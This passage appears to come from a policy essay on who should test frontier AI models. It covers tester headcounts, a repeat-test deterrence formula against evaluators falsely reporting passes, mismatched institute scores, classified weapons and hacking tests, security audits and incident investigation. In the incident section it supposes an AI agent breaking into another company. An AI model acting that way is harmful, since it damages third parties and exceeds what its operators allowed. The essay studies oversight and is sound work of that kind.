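| Medical devices | 1,207 | 185 | 6.54 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 161 | 0.19 | Under 30 |

Even without the last row, the estimates range from 100 to 2,000 people. The highest is the least reliable because it depends on a guess that the US spends $0.36 billion on cybersecurity for nuclear plants, which Stein and colleagues reached by splitting up a global market estimate. Using sales of nuclear electricity, which are far larger, would have produced a much smaller ratio. The arithmetic is also inconsistent, since 36 divided by 0.36 is 100, which would mean 2,500 staff.

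The main problem is that the amount of testing needed does not depend on revenue, so better revenue figures would not solve it. If AI sales rose fourfold while the same companies released the same number of models, the estimated number of testers would also rise fourfold. A dangerous model that its developer gave away would add nothing to the estimate. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry need not match the demand for audits.

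They also asked 11 specialists how much work it would take to audit one model or major update. This is a more sensible starting point. If the risks prove high, the specialists expected four kinds of test to need 10 to 100 people each for a month: attacks by subject experts, deeper attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects. For an illustrative ten models a year, that comes to

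10 models × 4 kinds of test × (10 to 100) person-months ÷ 12 months ≈ 33 to 333 full-time staff.

The range is still tenfold, and the estimates date from early 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work, so they give only a rough sense of scale. The safety unit at the EU's AI Office has about 40 people, so it could cover only the low end of the range, and only by neglecting its other duties. It has to leave much of the testing to others and check their work.

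### What a repeat test achieves

A simple, illustrative calculation shows why those checks matter. Suppose an evaluator can gain an amount *G* by falsely reporting that a model passed a test, perhaps because the developer will hire it again. The regulator has a random share *r* of tests repeated. Each repeat exposes a false pass with probability *d*, and the evaluator then pays a penalty *P*. Cheating does not pay if

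*r* × *d* × *P* > *G*, or equivalently *P* > *G* ÷ (*r* × *d*).

If the regulator repeats a fifth of the tests (*r* = 0.2) and a repeat exposes four false passes in five (*d* = 0.8), the chance of catching any one false pass is 0.16. The penalty must then be more than 6.25 times the gain. An evaluator that reports five independent false passes will be caught at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 0.58.

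If the regulator never repeats a test, *r* is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

The required penalty is a little lower if an evaluator that is caught also loses the gain, for example by having to return its fee. It falls to 5.25 times the gain under the version of the condition in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), assuming honest and dishonest reports cost the same.

A regulator might try to save money by running fewer checks and imposing harsher penalties. If it repeated one test in 50, the penalty would have to exceed 62.5 times the gain. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies two limits on this strategy: penalties usually have a maximum, and a check can lead to a false accusation.

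Both limits apply to AI. The EU's AI Act caps the fine for breaking its rules on general-purpose models at 3 per cent of a large developer's annual turnover. If a developer faked its own test and the same odds of detection applied, the maximum fine would deter it only if it stood to gain less than 0.48 per cent of turnover. Releasing a model a few months early could be worth more than that, although the Commission could also restrict the model. False accusations are also a danger, because honest evaluators often get different results.

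### Who should do the repeats

The calculation shows that someone must repeat some of the tests, but it does not show that the regulator needs its own laboratory. A second outside evaluator could repeat them, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The regulator would still have three jobs it could not safely hand to either evaluator.

The regulator has to choose which tests are repeated. A random choice stops evaluators from predicting which ones will be repeated, but the regulator may also want to repeat every test of an especially dangerous ability. To make these choices, it has to recognise which abilities are new and which results look suspicious.

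The regulator also has to resolve conflicting results, which can be hard even when nobody has a reason to cheat. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems and got scores that differed by more than 5 percentage points.

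The three teams shared their code and logs and found that they had set different token limits and extracted the model's answers in different ways. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent. On a reading test, the American score was almost 10 points higher than the British one, mainly because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model. These were easy public tests of a model that anyone could download. A regulator facing a similar gap on a secret hacking test would need someone who could read the code and find the cause.

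The third job is to notice when both evaluators make the same mistake. Many evaluators use one AI model to grade another's behaviour. In a joint exercise on AI agents published by the AI Security Institute, the grading models often disagreed with human annotators and could not reliably replace them. If two evaluators use similar grading models, they may agree on a wrong answer. In the calculation, *d* would then be zero for that kind of mistake, however many tests the regulator repeated.

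A regulator could do these jobs with a small team of experienced testers, enough computing power to investigate a disputed result, and access to the model. This resembles the nuclear industry's idea of an "intelligent customer", though the team would need more hands-on practice than that term suggests. How much more the regulator should do itself depends on the task.

### Biological weapons tests that use classified knowledge

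Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information about dangerous pathogens and deep access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues adapt the three-step rule to decide who should develop a test, and they assign this one to public bodies. Some people in private industry hold security clearances, but large-scale private work with classified material is difficult and, for the most sensitive material, can be impossible.

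An AI regulator may not have the necessary secrets either, so it might have to borrow people from an agency that does. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a precedent in which staff from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it was allowed to see.

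Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous conversations. In a preliminary test on artificial examples, the filter caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons questions and raised no false alarms. In real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. This is the company's own account, but it shows that officials can give a developer something useful without revealing the secrets.

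The American testing centre can now make similar arrangements with more companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the testing will take place in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to ExecutiveGov.

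Much biological testing, such as measuring how well a model helps someone fix a failed laboratory procedure, requires no classified information. Thurnherr and colleagues propose paying several outside groups to develop tests of whether a model makes public information more useful to a would-be attacker. The EU's contract with FAR.AI and SecureBio could cover that kind of work, leaving a much smaller set of tests for officials with security clearances.

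Few people can find mistakes in secret tests. President Trump told agencies to build a classified benchmark for AI hacking abilities in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in June. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it by September.

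The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. It proposes a second assessment by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but classified biological tests need a second opinion because they too lack an outside check.

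### Routine benchmarks

A routine benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. The specialists Stein and colleagues consulted thought one to three people could run a set of automated benchmarks in a week. An outside firm can run them, or the developer can if the regulator repeats a sample.

The regulator should specify the exact model version, the instructions, the token limit and the scoring method before testing starts. Otherwise it may spend more time explaining differences between results than it would have spent running the benchmark itself. It should also receive the full logs, because the three institutes could not have found the errors in their mathematics test from a final score alone.

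Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own tester only if the risk is well understood and the procedure is standard. A benchmark can be easy to run even when the risk it tests for is poorly understood. If a regulator plans to use the score as evidence that a model cannot help an attacker, it should appoint the tester itself.

A test can be critical even if it needs only black-box access. Zero Energy, one of the British institute's most important tests, did not examine the models' internal workings. Thurnherr and colleagues propose paying outside groups to develop black-box hacking tests, because many security experts work outside government and most of the information is not classified. That makes sense for building the tests, but a regulator should judge how critical a test is by the harm a wrong result could cause, and only then consider the level of access.

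### Security audits

A security audit examines whether an intruder or a dishonest employee could steal a developer's model or tamper with it. Private firms already do similar work for other industries, using penetration testers who attack a company's systems with its permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that good penetration testers look for unexpected ways in and combine several small weaknesses, then work with the company to fix them.

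The specialists estimated that a cybersecurity audit would take two to five people one month, and that one to three people could judge the results in another month. A regulator could therefore buy most of this work from an outside firm, which it should choose itself. The regulator's staff would read the full report and check later that the developer had fixed the problems. They would have to guard the report, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would be very useful to a thief.

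Stein and colleagues make an exception for security audits that involve information whose disclosure could harm the public. If the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, a realistic test may have to imitate methods that only a government knows, so a national cybersecurity agency would be better placed to run it.

### Incident investigation

Stein and colleagues do not treat incident investigation as a separate kind of audit, but their first step suggests that a public body should do it. After an AI agent breaks into another company, for example, investigators may not know what went wrong, the evidence is confidential, and the developer has a strong interest in an innocent explanation.

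*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the information investigators need: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent could use. It recommends that governments require companies to keep and share such records, and that governments build the technical capacity to investigate the causes of incidents. Private investigators can help search the records, but they depend on the developer for access, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

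But the regulator may be the wrong public body to lead the investigation. If it had accepted a faulty test before the incident, it would be investigating its own mistake. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to aviation, where the FAA regulates airlines and the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from both, investigates accidents. Without that separation, according to the paper, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

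A full-sized investigation agency would be hard to staff, because it would compete with the regulator and the developers for the same few experts. A small permanent office could instead borrow testers from a public institute after an incident, provided they had not worked on the model's earlier tests. The office would need the legal power to demand logs and rerun the model without the regulator's permission.

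### Whether testers should also judge the results

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that producing facts and analysing them are different jobs that probably need different skills. He sees little benefit in having penetration testers work in the same organisation as the people who assess a developer's overall risk. He also expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts, with developers reporting the rest. If he is right, a regulator might do better to hire good analysts and leave the testing to others.

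His argument works best when a test finds a problem. If a penetration tester manages to copy a model, an analyst who doesn't know how to repeat the attack can still see that the developer's security is poor. A test that finds nothing is harder to judge, because the analyst may need to know how the test was built to tell whether the testers tried hard enough.

One organisation can also do both jobs. Shlegeris's own list of assessments includes both METR's tests of dangerous abilities and its review of an Anthropic risk report. A regulator could have one group run or repeat tests and another decide what the results mean, so that nobody judged their own work. If staff moved between the groups every year or two, the people judging the results would also have recent experience of testing.
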